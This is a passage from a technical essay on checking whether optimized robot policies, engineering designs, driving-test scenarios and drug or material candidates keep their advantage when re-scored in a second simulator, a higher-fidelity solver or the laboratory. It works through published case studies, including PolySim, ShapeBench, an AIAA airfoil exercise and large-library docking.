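Lei and colleagues then trained policies in several simulators at once. Policies trained in Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim and Genesis together succeeded in about 56% of attempts in MuJoCo, which was not used in training. That is 53 percentage points better than training in Isaac Sim alone, the comparison that Lei and colleagues highlight, but only 6 points better than training in Isaac Gym alone. Six points is about 9 attempts in 140, so a single motion improving from one success in ten to ten in ten would account for the difference. Adding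 simulators did not always help. Policies trained in Isaac Sim and Genesis together succeeded in 10.0% of attempts in MuJoCo, slightly less than those trained in Genesis alone.

Another test used a single motion and compared joint training with randomized physical parameters:

| Training | Success in MuJoCo |
|---|---|
| Isaac Gym, randomized parameters | 0.100 |
| Isaac Sim, randomized parameters | 0.100 |
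| Isaac Sim and Isaac Gym | 0.100 |
| Isaac Sim, Isaac Gym and Genesis | 1.000 |

Genesis clearly made a difference here. The Isaac Gym policy with randomized parameters had also succeeded in every Genesis trial, so passing in one additional engine did not predict success in another. However, one motion is a small sample, and 0.100 may be one success in ten trials.

Lei and colleagues report that policies trained in several simulators with randomized parameters all worked on a real G1. They give no trial counts, and they did not run the single-simulator policies on the robot. The experiment therefore can't show whether failure in MuJoCo predicts failure on hardware.

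### What PolySim's theorem assumes

Lei and colleagues also offer a proof that mixing simulators narrows the gap to reality, which they define as the largest difference between simulated and real return over all policies. The mixture in the theorem picks one simulator at random at every step, with fixed weights, and they claim its gap is no larger than that of the best single simulator.

The proof assumes that some set of weights brings the mixture closer to reality than any single simulator, judged by the worst error over all states and actions. It then uses the best possible weights. It also treats an upper limit on each simulator's gap as if it were the gap itself.

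The main assumption is stronger than it sounds, because mixing does not cancel opposite errors when the real motion is predictable. Suppose that a foot really slides 10 centimetres and two simulators predict 9 and 11. The mixture predicts 9 half the time and 11 the other half, so its average error is still 1 centimetre. Mixing reduces the worst error only if the simulators go wrong in different situations, as in this example:

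| Simulator | Error when landing (cm) | Error when sliding (cm) | Worst error (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Half A, half B | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Equal thirds | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

The best weights leave out simulator C and reduce the worst error from 6 to 4. Equal weights give a larger worst error than A or B alone. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for equal-weight training, and choosing better weights would require measurements of the real robot. Lei and colleagues do not state how they divided training between simulators. Their training also keeps each simulated robot in one engine, whereas the theorem's mixture switches engines at random between steps.

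### Separating exploits, overfitting and porting errors

A policy that falls over in the second engine may have exploited a fault in the first. It may instead have overfitted, which means that it depends on details of the source simulator that are not necessarily wrong, such as an exact motor delay. Or the tester may have made a porting error. The success rate looks the same in all three cases, but further tests usually give different results:

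| Test | Porting error | Overfitting | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a control policy in the second engine | Usually fails too | Works | Works |
| Vary mass, friction and delay in the source simulator | Score holds | Score drops | Score may hold or drop |
| Refine steps or change contact settings in the source simulator | Score holds | Score usually holds | Score drops if the change affects the fault |
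| Train a new policy in the second engine | Often reaches a similar score | Reaches a similar score | Usually falls short |

Training a new policy in the second engine shows whether the performance is possible there. It gives little information about joint order, because a new policy can learn any numbering. If the new policy also falls short, its training may have gone badly, so several training runs are necessary.

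If an exploit relies on the contact equations, smaller time steps and more solver iterations may not remove it. The tester can then look in the recorded forces for violations of the three contact rules: a normal force between bodies that do not touch, friction above μ times the normal force, or friction that does not oppose the sliding. All policies in a given engine will show some violations, so the tester can check whether the robot travels further or faster during them under the optimized policy than under the control.

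These tests answer only part of the question for PolySim. In the one-motion test, the policy trained in three simulators succeeded in MuJoCo, so the motion is possible there and the port works for at least one policy. That makes a gross error such as a wrong joint order unlikely. A smaller mismatch in the motors could still make the single-simulator policies fail, since training in several simulators may teach a policy to tolerate it. The published results include no policy trained in MuJoCo and no comparison of contact forces, so they do not distinguish overfitting to a simulator from exploiting its numerical errors.

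Policies do not always perform much worse in a second engine. *UniLab* (2026) describes a test in both directions between two engines, with 100 episodes for each combination. The success rate stayed at 1.00 for walking, a dance and a wall flip, and dropped noticeably only for a shuttle run. Each policy kept its original reward weights in the other engine, so a change in score could not come from a change in the reward's definition.

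The PhySA experiments by Fu and colleagues show two other ways an advantage can disappear. Their training method was designed to make a simulated humanoid move more smoothly. In one long training run in MuJoCo, it reduced joint acceleration by 59.5% compared with an earlier method. In Isaac Lab the reduction was only 2.2%, which is within the noise. A retained gain of 0.04 (2.2/59.5) would normally suggest an exploit, but three new training runs in MuJoCo gave an average reduction of just 7.2%, which could be chance, so the method had little dependable advantage even in MuJoCo.

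Measured joint acceleration also depended on the engine's settings, rising almost fivefold when Fu and colleagues retrained the policy in MuJoCo with a physics step of 1/60 of a second. Acceleration is computed from differences between successive velocities, so brief contact spikes can dominate it. A tester who uses such a metric should compute it over the same time interval in both engines.

### Driving tests in two industrial simulators

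In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) searched for failures instead of good performance. They tested PeVi, a camera-based system that warns drivers about pedestrians, in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. An optimizer varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, position and direction to find collisions or near misses. They counted a collision or near miss as a safety violation if PeVi also failed to detect the pedestrian. In such a search, simulator error can produce a failure that would not happen on a real road.

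The searches produced 400 scenarios in each simulator. Borg and colleagues then ran every scenario in the other one:

| Scenarios found in | Violations there | Also violations in the other simulator |
|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 | 78 (34%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 (90%) |

Thus, either a third or nine-tenths of the violations occurred in both simulators, depending on which one the search had used. One possible reason is that violations occur under a wider range of conditions in PreScan, including most of the conditions that produce them in Pro-SiVIC. The overlap would then be a small share of PreScan's violations and a large share of Pro-SiVIC's.

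The scenarios without a violation serve as a rough comparison group. Of the 171 PreScan scenarios in which PeVi detected the pedestrian, 38 (22%) produced violations in Pro-SiVIC. A violation in PreScan therefore raised the chance of one in Pro-SiVIC only from 22% to 34%. In the other direction, from Pro-SiVIC to PreScan, none of the 164 scenarios without a violation produced one.

Of the 151 PreScan violations that disappeared, 106 were no longer even near misses, because the car and the pedestrian stayed further apart. In the other 45, PeVi detected the pedestrian after all. The cause could be the pedestrian's motion, the camera models or PeVi itself. Borg and colleagues had removed buildings and shadows to make the scenes similar, but the two simulators still used different human figures, which ran differently.

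The port also caused PeVi to lose about 20% of the messages from Pro-SiVIC, which arrived faster than PeVi could process them. Borg and colleagues ran each scenario 20 times and used the most frequent result, which they judged enough to remove the effect of the lost messages.

How closely the simulators agreed also depended on the metric. When the Pro-SiVIC scenarios ran in PreScan, the pedestrian's minimum distance from the warning area differed by at most 1 metre in 87% of cases, but the minimum time to collision differed by more than 3.5 seconds in 49%. This was partly because PeVi's software recorded the time as 4 seconds when the sensor detected nobody, so a small difference in detection could look like a large difference in motion.

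In both simulators, every scenario in which the car drove at 72 kilometres an hour or more was a violation. With no road tests, nobody can tell which simulator was right in the scenarios where they disagreed.

### Checking agreement against hardware

Isaac Lab's guide states that policies that pass in a second simulator are much more likely to succeed on real robots, but it gives no figures. *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (2026) provides some evidence. It trained policies in Isaac Gym, then tested them on a real excavator and in a second simulator, based on the AGX Dynamics engine, that models soil more accurately. The full method succeeded in more than 90% of trials in both settings. A simple controller and a version of the method without the main parameter randomization each succeeded in less than 20% of trials in both settings.

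The second simulator therefore correctly separated the good method from the poor ones. This ranking was easy because the differences were very large. The obstacles also differed, with logs and rocks in the simulator and I-shaped and L-shaped objects in the real tests. The result supports using a second engine to reject policies that clearly don't work, but it doesn't show that the engine can rank policies of similar quality.

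*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes measures for that harder task, including the correlation between simulated and real success rates. Another measure, the mean maximum rank violation, penalizes ranking errors more when the policies' real success rates are further apart. For each policy, the tester finds every other policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, takes the largest difference in real success rate, and averages these values over all policies. For example, if three policies succeed on the real robot at rates of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and the simulator swaps the last two, the values are 0, 0.1 and 0.1, and the average is 0.067. Swapping the first two instead would give 0.2.

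A few real trials can also correct the simulator's success rate. The tester runs the policy under matching conditions in the simulator and on the robot, then calculates:

corrected rate = simulated rate over many trials + average of (real result − simulated result) over the paired trials

If the policy succeeds in 85% of 1,000 simulated trials, and 40 paired trials give 32 simulated successes but 28 real ones, the paired success rates differ by 10 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 85 − 10 = 75%. *Physical AI* cites work in which this approach needed 20% to 25% fewer hardware trials than testing on hardware alone for a similar margin of error. The correction applies only to the policies and conditions in the paired trials. A policy that exploits an error may have a much larger simulation bias than ordinary policies, so the paired trials must include the optimized policy.

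## Re-scoring engineering designs with a higher-fidelity solver

A second physics engine is usually about as detailed as the first. Designers of aircraft, electronics and wind farms more often re-score finished designs in a slower solver that includes physics the source simulator leaves out. This can expose model-form error if the slower solver represents the effect that gives the design its high score.

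### What each step of a fidelity ladder adds

Engineers call the available methods a fidelity ladder. It typically has four levels:

- A surrogate predicts the score from earlier results without solving any physical equations.
- A reduced model solves simplified equations. XFOIL, a widely used airfoil program, treats the air as frictionless except in a thin layer along the surface and in the wake, and describes that layer by averages across its thickness.
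- A full field solver calculates quantities such as velocity, pressure or stress throughout a mesh. Computational fluid dynamics (CFD) is the usual example. Most CFD still approximates turbulence, while the more expensive large-eddy simulation calculates the larger eddies directly.
- Measurement includes effects that nobody modelled. It also has errors of its own, because sensors are imperfect and the built object differs from the drawing.

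Re-scoring a design with a solver one fidelity level higher tests only the approximations made at lower levels. For example, re-scoring a surrogate's best-scoring design in the solver that produced its training data shows how well the surrogate fits that solver. It doesn't reveal the solver's own errors, because the surrogate learned them too.

Cost limits how many designs a tester can re-score. Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues (2026), in *ShapeBench*, a collection of 103 aerodynamic design tasks, list these computing times per design:

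| Task | Surrogate | Slower solver |
|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 1.2 CPU milliseconds | 0.5 CPU seconds |
| Blended-wing aircraft | 0.3 CPU seconds | 3 GPU hours |
| Passenger car | 72 CPU seconds | 90 CPU hours |
| Delta wing | 0.1 GPU seconds | 450 CPU hours |

Re-scoring 3,000 airfoils at half a second each takes about 25 minutes on one processor core. Re-scoring ten delta wings would take about 35 hours on a 128-core machine. A tester who can do only ten runs should still use some of them for controls.

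### Choosing the checking solver

The following procedure applies to most design problems:

1. Find out where the winner's lead comes from. Split the score into physical parts, such as friction drag and shock drag, and compare the winner with a control.
2. Choose a solver that calculates the decisive part from more basic equations. If the winner leads because of a weaker shock wave, XFOIL is no use, because it doesn't model shocks.
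3. Run that solver on a measured case that shows the same effect.
4. Refine its mesh for both the winner and the control.
5. Match the operating conditions. In ShapeBench's blended-wing tasks, the program adjusts each design's angle of attack until the surrogate predicts a prescribed lift. The tester has to repeat this adjustment in the checking solver, because the old angle may give a different lift there, and with it a different drag.
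6. Score the controls and several other leading candidates in the same way.

Hothazie, Crunteanu and colleagues (2025) write that designers have often optimized shapes with potential-flow solvers, which represent the effects of viscosity poorly, and that such shapes may not perform as expected in a more detailed analysis. The second step should catch this mismatch.

The checking solver also has to calculate the quantity that matters. The drag score in the blended-wing tasks is the average skin friction over the surface, which leaves out pressure drag. A shape could reduce friction while increasing pressure drag, and a CFD run that calculated only friction would still show an improvement. Fazliani and colleagues therefore ran an additional study with total drag, which includes both.

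Adding physics to a model can improve some predictions and worsen others. Yeh compared versions of a finite-element model with the measured warping of a power module. Without creep (slow, permanent deformation) in the solder, the model's error in predicted warping was 0.4% after soldering and 68% at the end of production. With creep, the errors were 14.1% and 17.5%.

### Airfoils and cars in ShapeBench

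The airfoil tasks use NeuralFoil, a neural network trained on XFOIL's results. In the multi-point task, which minimized a weighted average of drag over several flight conditions, NeuralFoil differed from XFOIL by at most 2.67% on the optimizers' best designs. In the single-point task, which maximized the lift-to-drag ratio, the difference was about 9% for the best design and up to about 18% for some designs that the search explored.

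Fazliani and colleagues give two reasons for the larger gap. The first is that a ratio can amplify errors. If the surrogate overestimates lift by 4% and underestimates drag by 4%, the ratio comes out 8% too high (1.04/0.96 = 1.083). Errors in the same direction would largely cancel, but a search for the highest ratio favours designs whose errors don't cancel. It also favours designs with low drag, where the same absolute error is a larger fraction of the drag. An error of 0.0003 is 3% of a drag coefficient of 0.010, but 6% of one of 0.005.

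The second reason is that the search reached the edge of NeuralFoil's reliable range. A multi-point score offers some protection, because an error at one flight condition affects only that condition's share of the average.

A percentage gap does not show how much of an improvement survived. Suppose XFOIL lowers the winner's ratio by 9% and the control's by 1%. If NeuralFoil scored them at 150 and 100, they fall to 136.5 and 99, a retained gain of 0.75. If NeuralFoil scored them at 110 and 100, they fall to 100.1 and 99, a retained gain of 0.11.

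XFOIL is itself approximate, particularly when the flow separates from much of the wing or approaches the speed of sound. A small gap between NeuralFoil and XFOIL therefore shows that NeuralFoil reproduced XFOIL well, but not that the airfoil would have low drag in a wind tunnel. Checking that requires a full-field solver or a measurement.

Designs in the passenger-car task are hard to judge because the benchmark has no CFD solver to check new ones. Its surrogate was trained on data from 12,000 CFD simulations run under a restricted licence. All the optimizers found cars with very low predicted drag and visibly drooping rear ends. The automated diagnosis, which combines fixed checks with a language model's assessment, was that the search had probably exploited the surrogate. The recommended fix was a minimum ground clearance at the rear.

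However, Fazliani and colleagues also describe low-clearance cars as aerodynamically favourable but physically implausible. If so, the low drag could be real, and the fault would be the missing clearance rule. Running CFD on one drooping car and one ordinary car would help decide between the explanations, and would take about 180 CPU hours.

### Power modules at the edge of the design space

Yeh's search for better power modules shows where an optimizer can find surrogate errors. Yeh trained the surrogates on 48 finite-element simulations, which took about 2.9 hours each, and tested them on another 12. The optimizers then evaluated the surrogates 20,000 times per run to look for the best trade-offs between warping, ceramic stress and solder strain. The ceramic-stress metric depended on the mesh.

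The designs they found clustered at the limits of the permitted layer thicknesses. For one optimizer, 82% of the final designs had at least one thickness within 1% of a limit, and for the other the figure was 69%. Training data were sparse there. Finite-element runs of 13 selected designs gave these results:

| Quantity | Surrogate error on the selected designs | Best selected design | Best of the original 60 |
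|---|---|---|---|
| Warping (micrometres) | at most 1.1% | 245.3 | 257.6 |
| Ceramic stress (megapascals) | up to 26% too low | 12.9 | 10.6 |

Finite-element simulations confirmed the improvement in warping. The surrogate had predicted a ceramic stress of about 9.6 megapascals for the most promising designs, lower than in any of the 60 original simulations, but the finite-element values were about 13. The designs chosen for low solder strain also did worse than predicted, with errors of up to 33%.

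The surrogate had already predicted ceramic stress poorly on the 12 test designs, explaining only about 31% of the variation, compared with about 99% for warping. Cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training data, had given a higher figure of 81% for ceramic stress. The three largest test errors were all in designs with thin ceramic and thick copper on both sides, a combination that appeared only once in the training data.

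A prediction can be accurate even when the design is at a limit. The design with the least warping had all three thicknesses at their limits, yet the surrogate's predictions were off by only 0.8% for warping and 0.3% for ceramic stress. The surrogate's accuracy depends on which quantity it predicts and where the design lies in the design space.

Yeh then added the 13 re-scored designs to the training data, refitted the surrogates and repeated the search. For the designs with the best overall balance, the ceramic-stress error fell from 13–17% to at most 2.5%. For the designs with the lowest predicted stress, it fell from 26% to about 10%, and another round with eight more designs barely reduced it. The remaining error is no larger than the metric's mesh error, so Yeh could not tell how much of it came from the surrogate.

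The new searches chose designs near some of those just added to the training set, so low errors on them are weak evidence of a general repair. The error on four designs that were in neither training set is a better test, and it fell from 14.0% to 6.7%. The repair made the predictions more accurate but did not produce a better design, since no re-scored design had a lower ceramic stress than the best of the original 60.

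The surrogate matched the finite-element model's warping to within 0.5% on average, but the finite-element model's own prediction for the original module was about 15% too low, at 287 micrometres compared with a measured average of 339. The best design's 4.8% advantage in warping is much smaller than this error. The advantage would still hold if the finite-element model made about the same error on every design, but the measurements cover only one design.

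### Band-stop and band-pass surfaces

*Physics-Informed Uncertainty Enables Reliable AI-driven Design* (Xue, Ooi and colleagues, 2026) studied surfaces whose repeated metal pattern filters radio waves between 20 and 30 gigahertz. A surface can either block a range of frequencies (band-stop) or let one through (band-pass). Each pattern is a symmetrical grid of 18 by 18 pixels, which allows about 35 trillion designs. The surrogate was a neural network developed with 10,000 random patterns that an electromagnetic solver had scored.

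The optimizer was a particle swarm, a group of candidate designs that move through the design space together. In the standard version, each candidate is drawn towards its own best result so far and towards the best result of the whole group. After each run, a full solver re-scored the leading designs. A run succeeded if its best re-scored design differed from the target transmission by less than 0.1 on average. The table gives the success rates over 100 runs:

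| Search method | Band-stop | Band-pass |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate, with a group best | 10% | 0% |
| Surrogate, without a group best | 28% | 99% |
| Full solver for every score, without a group best | 79% | 100% |

The standard search failed on both targets, although in most runs the surrogate predicted a difference below 0.05. If the surrogate wrongly predicts that a design is good, that design can remain the group best for the rest of the run and attract all the others. Removing the group best almost eliminated the problem for the band-pass target, but the band-stop search still did much worse than a search with the full solver.

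Xue and colleagues attribute the contrast to the training data. Many random patterns were already close to the band-pass target, with differences of around 0.1, while most were around 0.3 from the band-stop target. The search for a band-pass surface could therefore stay among designs similar to the surrogate's training data. Even so, the standard search had its worst result on the band-pass target. Xue and colleagues suggest that the surrogate tended to predict band-pass behaviour even for patterns that were unlike its training data and did not have that behaviour.

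The 99% is the share of runs in which at least one re-scored design passed, not the chance that the surrogate's favourite design works. Without a group best, each run supplied 30 designs for re-scoring, one from each iteration. If those designs were independent, a success rate of only 14% per design would give 99% per run, and the 28% for band-stop would correspond to about 1% per design. Re-scoring a varied shortlist can therefore find a design that passes even when most of the surrogate's individual predictions are wrong.

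The surrogate's predictions could also be checked without a solver. For these surfaces, the transmission coefficient T and the reflection coefficient R, both complex numbers, must satisfy:

T = 1 + R

The network predicted T and R separately, so its predictions can violate the equation, and any that do must be wrong. On 1,000 test patterns, the size of the violation had a rank correlation of 0.53 to 0.75 with the prediction error. The disagreement between ten separately trained networks predicted the error about as well. The size of the violation can therefore be used to choose designs for re-scoring with little computation. It can't confirm a design, because T and R can both be wrong and still satisfy the equation.

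### Seven airfoils assessed by one team

In 2013 a discussion group of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics asked teams to reduce the pressure drag of the NACA0012, a standard symmetrical airfoil, at 85% of the speed of sound without making it thinner at any point. Teams modeled the flow with the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. *An Example of a Pitfall in Aerodynamic Shape Optimization* (Destarac, Carrier and colleagues, 2018) reports how ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, re-scored seven entries from six teams along with the original airfoil, using its own solver and the same series of grids for every airfoil.

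The table gives the drag in counts, where one count is a drag coefficient of 0.0001:

| Airfoil | Coarse grid | Medium grid | Fine grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| NACA0012 (control) | 473.3 | 471.6 | 471.2 |
| ONERA, second entry | 52.3 | 32.5 | 27.9 |
| McGill University | 69.0 | 40.6 | 31.8 |
| ONERA, first entry | 58.3 | 40.8 | 36.7 |
| University of Toronto | 54.0 | 44.5 | 42.4 |
| NASA and Stanford | 84.9 | 55.1 | 44.7 |
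| Boeing | 99.6 | 87.7 | 85.0 |
| University of Bristol | 106.3 | 89.8 | 86.1 |

Every entry kept a drag reduction of more than 80%. In this case, discretization error overstated the drag of the optimized shapes, because their blunt noses create steep pressure changes that a coarse grid turns into false drag. Refining the grid lowered the computed drag of the NASA and Stanford entry by 40 counts and that of the control by only 2. In the ranking, the McGill entry rose from fourth to second and the Toronto entry fell from second to fourth.

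These final figures came from a revised procedure. In the first assessment, ONERA's finer grids gave about 90 drag counts for the McGill airfoil, although its designers had found about 40 with several solvers. The results differed because the equations have two valid solutions for this shape. One has a single supersonic region on each side of the airfoil, while the other has two on each side, each ending in a shock, and produces much more drag.

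The solver's solution depends on where the calculation starts. Destarac and colleagues changed the flight speed in steps as small as a ten-thousandth of the speed of sound, starting each calculation from the previous result. As they lowered the speed, the flow stayed in the low-drag state until just below the design speed, then jumped to the high-drag state. When they raised the speed, the flow stayed in the high-drag state beyond the point of that jump. On the coarse grid, every entry except Boeing's showed a sudden jump as the speed fell.

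For the final assessment, ONERA started each calculation slightly above the design speed so that it would reach the low-drag solution. This made the comparison consistent but gave each design the more favourable of its two scores. Someone deciding whether to build such an airfoil would want both scores, because a slight loss of speed could trigger the higher drag.

The case also shows that two correct solvers can disagree by a factor of two on the same shape and equations. A tester who sees such a gap can restart each solver from the other's solution, or approach the design condition from both sides. If each solver can produce both flows, neither score is a numerical artifact.

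ONERA's assessment changed the solver and the grid but kept the same equations, so it doesn't test the effect of leaving out viscosity. One of ONERA's own entries ranked first in ONERA's solver, so an assessment by a second team would make the ranking more convincing.

### Wind-farm layouts under competing wake models

Wind turbines slow the air behind them, so a wind farm's output depends on where each turbine stands relative to the others' wakes. Designers usually estimate this output with engineering wake models, which replace the full flow equations with simple formulas. *Best Practices for Wake Model and Optimization Algorithm Selection* (Baker, Stanley and colleagues, 2019) describes a comparison organized for the International Energy Agency's Wind Task 37. Each participant arranged nine turbines within a circular boundary, using a wake model and an optimizer they chose. They then each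 recalculated every layout's energy production with their own wake model.

The wake formula that Baker and colleagues supplied for a companion exercise shows why the choice of model matters. For a turbine five rotor diameters directly behind another, the formula gives a 24% reduction in wind speed. At the wind speed in the exercise, this reduces the turbine's power to 22% of its rated value, because power falls steeply as the wind slows. Moving the turbine one rotor diameter to the side raises its power to 83% of the rated value.

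If the real wake were 20% wider, and therefore weaker at its centre, the same formula would give 40% and 80%, so the benefit of moving the turbine would drop from 61 percentage points to 40. An optimizer can therefore exploit a wake model that makes wakes too narrow, and the checking solver has to represent their width well. Baker and colleagues deliberately chose a wind speed at which any slowdown reduces power, so wakes matter more in this exercise than they would in stronger wind.

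Two participants found similar layouts, and this arrangement scored highest in all five participants' models. This is some evidence that the arrangement does not exploit an error in just one model, because such an error would not have raised the score in the others. But engineering wake models can share simplifications, and all the participants used the same wind data, so the agreement does not rule out a shared error.

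Scoring every layout under every model can expose a weak search as well as a simulator error. For three participants, someone else's layout scored higher than their own under their own model, so their searches had missed a better one. Baker and colleagues could not tell whether the winners had a better optimizer or a wake model that was easier to optimize.

Baker and colleagues limited the farm to nine turbines so that large-eddy simulation of the layouts would be computationally feasible, but they drew their 2019 conclusions from the wake models alone. Those conclusions may not apply to larger farms, because O'Neill, Réthoré and colleagues (2025) found in *Wind Farm Layout Optimization Accounting for Uncertainty in Model Selection* that wake models agreed better on larger farms.

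Higher-fidelity evidence exists for a related problem, in which operators turn turbines slightly away from the wind to steer their wakes past the turbines behind. The *FarmConners wind farm flow control benchmark* compared blind predictions from 13 participants with field observations and high-fidelity simulations. Most models agreed well with these references, especially when the upstream turbines were turned only a little. An optimizer that chose larger angles would rely on the models where they had less support.

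## Re-scoring molecules and materials with independent methods

Chemists also use slower methods to re-score the results of fast searches, but their searches cover far more candidates. A drug search can score more than a billion molecules, so it will find errors that affect only one molecule in 100,000. Chemists can then make dozens or hundreds of the highest-scoring molecules and test them in the laboratory, which gives unusually direct evidence of how well a re-check works.

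### What each method approximates

A docking program places a small molecule in a pocket of a protein, tries many positions and shapes, and estimates how strongly the molecule would bind. *Ten quick tips to perform meaningful and reproducible molecular docking calculations* points out that docking scores often leave out entropy, which includes the freedom of movement a molecule loses when it binds. Some programs also leave out the surrounding water.

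Free-energy calculations are much slower. They use molecular dynamics, which simulates the motion of the atoms under a force field, a set of formulas and parameters for the forces between them. To compare molecules A and B, the program gradually turns A into B, once in the protein and once in water:

relative binding free energy = free energy of A → B in the protein − free energy of A → B in water

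At room temperature, a difference of about 1.4 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol) means one molecule binds ten times as strongly as the other. An absolute calculation makes a single molecule gradually disappear.

For materials, the usual method is density functional theory (DFT), which calculates a crystal's energy from its electron density. One term in that energy has no known exact formula, so chemists choose an approximation, called a functional. A learned potential is a surrogate for DFT, usually a neural network fitted to DFT energies and forces.

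| Method used in the search | Common re-check | What usually stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Docking score | Another solvent model or a free-energy calculation | The protein structure and the molecule's assumed chemical form |
| Learned potential | DFT | The list of competing materials |
| DFT with one functional | DFT with another functional | The starting arrangement of the atoms and the neglect of temperature |
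| Free-energy calculation | Another molecular dynamics package | The force field |

### False high scorers in larger libraries

In *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries*, Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023) docked between 344 million and 1.7 billion molecules against each of three receptors, then compared random subsets of different sizes. The scores of the top 5,000 molecules improved by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in library size. The best score improved faster, because faults in the scoring made the molecules at the very top look better than they were.

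The faults differed between targets. For the dopamine D4 receptor, the program favoured molecules bent into strained shapes. For the sigma-2 receptor, it underestimated the energy needed to strip water from some molecules, while others had wrong atomic charges or were the wrong tautomer (a form of the molecule with a hydrogen atom in a different place). In a sigma-2 screen of 1.3 billion molecules, more than 98% of the top 100 were wrong tautomers.

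Larger libraries can put more wrongly scored molecules at the top of the ranking, as an example from Lyu and colleagues shows. If 0.001% of molecules trigger a scoring error large enough to rank them above all others, a library of a million molecules contains 10 of them, which take up a tenth of the top 100. A library of a billion contains 10,000, which fill the top 100. The larger library also contains more good molecules, but a laboratory that tests only the top 100 will miss them.

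Tests before the screen are unlikely to reveal such rare errors, because at the same rate, a test set of 10,000 molecules would have only about a 10% chance of containing one. Fixing each fault once it is found helps, but the next target may expose a different one.

One remedy is to choose molecules from a wider range of ranks. Lyu and colleagues took 20 from each of five ranges: ranks 1–100, 101–1,000, 1,001–10,000, 10,001–100,000 and 100,001–1,000,000. If 10,000 false high scorers outranked everything else, they would fill the first three ranges and make up 60 of the 100 choices. In Lyu and colleagues' simulations of large libraries, this strategy reduced the share of false high scorers among the chosen molecules from 100% to between 25% and 50%. The loss in quality may be small, because the top million molecules in a billion-molecule screen can have very similar scores.

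Larger libraries can still be worthwhile. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* reports that a screen of 2.6 billion molecules produced more potent ligands (molecules that bind to the target) than one of 7 million. However, the smaller screen led to only 34 laboratory tests, too few for a firm comparison.

### Flagging the false high scorers and testing them

*Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a second scoring method could identify these molecules. The target was AmpC β-lactamase, a bacterial enzyme that breaks down antibiotics. An earlier project had docked 1.71 billion molecules against AmpC and tested more than 1,400 of the high scorers, according to Practical Fragments' *Catching virtual cheaters* (2024).

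Wu and colleagues re-scored the molecules with FACTS, which treats water as a continuous medium instead of simulating individual water molecules. When they plotted the new scores against the docking scores, most of the real inhibitors fell into one cluster. Of the 268 tested molecules outside it, 262 showed no activity even at 200 micromolar, so only 2% were active. For comparison, *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* reports 247 inhibitors among 1,293 high-ranking molecules tested against AmpC, or 19%.

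The method also worked on past screens of nine other targets, where it flagged 7% to 19% of the docking hits. It wrongly flagged one potent ligand for each of three targets and none for the other six.

These tests used molecules whose activity was already known. For a stronger test, Wu and colleagues chose 128 high-scoring molecules that nobody had tested against AmpC, classified them, and then had them made:

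| Classification | Tested | Inhibited AmpC at 200 micromolar | Inactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as likely artifacts | 39 | 0 | 39 |
| Not flagged | 89 | 51 (57%) | 38 |

All 39 flagged molecules failed to meet even the lenient threshold of 200 micromolar, which is strong evidence that the flag works. Since none of the 39 was active, the true share of active molecules among flagged ones is probably below about 7%. Only 19 of the unflagged molecules had an inhibition constant below 50 micromolar, which indicates stronger binding.

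The re-check missed 38 of the 77 inactive molecules. Lyu and colleagues distinguish rare molecules that exploit a flaw in the scoring from the many whose scores are only moderately too high. FACTS can expose the rare ones if it lacks the same flaw. The others look ordinary in both methods, so a molecule that passes the re-check is worth testing but may not bind.

The laboratory test can also give false results. Some molecules clump together and inhibit AmpC without fitting its pocket, so Wu and colleagues checked the ten most potent inhibitors and found that one formed clumps.

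### Choosing the second scoring method

More computation did not always give a better check. According to Practical Fragments, GBMV, a more computationally demanding model that treats water as a continuous medium, identified at most 24 of the false high scorers and wrongly flagged nine real binders. Absolute free-energy calculations identified 37 and wrongly flagged no real binders.

Another project supports the use of absolute free-energy calculations. In *Shape-Based Virtual Screening of a Billion-Compound Library Identifies Mycobacterial Lipoamide Dehydrogenase Inhibitors*, chemists tested 88 molecules and found six inhibitors. Neither the docking score nor a shape-matching score separated the six from the rest, but the free-energy calculation ranked all six in its top 12. The calculation came after the laboratory tests, so it was not a blind prediction.

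Newer learned methods are not necessarily better than docking at separating active from inactive molecules. Co-folding models such as Boltz-2 and AlphaFold 3 predict the structure of a protein and a ligand together. On the 1,293 AmpC molecules, docking scored a randomly chosen inhibitor better than a randomly chosen inactive molecule 76.5% of the time, compared with 68.1% for Boltz-2's affinity score and 60.5% for AlphaFold 3's confidence score.

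This comparison does not rule out co-folding as a re-check, because a method that ranks molecules less accurately overall could still catch errors that docking misses. Before relying on co-folding, a tester can use it to score known binders and known non-binders that docking scored highly. It should flag only the non-binders.

The choice of method also depends on the likely error. FACTS changes the treatment of water, so it suits molecules that docking favours because the docking score underestimates the energy needed to remove water from them. A wrong tautomer is an input error, so re-scoring from the same prepared file may not detect it. The tester should therefore use a separate program to redetermine each leading molecule's tautomer, charges and shape.

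### False minima in learned potentials

Researchers searching for new materials start with many candidate structures and relax each one, which means moving the atoms toward lower energy until the forces on them almost vanish. Relaxation is much faster with a learned potential than with DFT.

As with other surrogates, the risk is greatest where training data are sparse. Most DFT data cover structures that researchers had a reason to calculate, often near a stable arrangement, and few include atoms unusually close together or in implausible bonding patterns. If the learned energy is too low for such structures, the learned forces can move the atoms into a false minimum, an arrangement that is stable only in the learned potential.

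The carbon search described by Lehman and colleagues exploited a similar weakness in a hand-built energy formula by putting every atom at the same point.

A DFT re-check of such a structure has four steps:

1. Calculate the DFT energy and forces without moving any atoms. Large forces show that the structure is not at a minimum in DFT.
2. Relax the structure in DFT, and record how far the atoms move and how much the energy falls.
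3. Compare the final energy with those of competing materials, calculated with the same settings.
4. Repeat the process for a known crystal of similar composition, starting from its relaxed structure in the learned potential.

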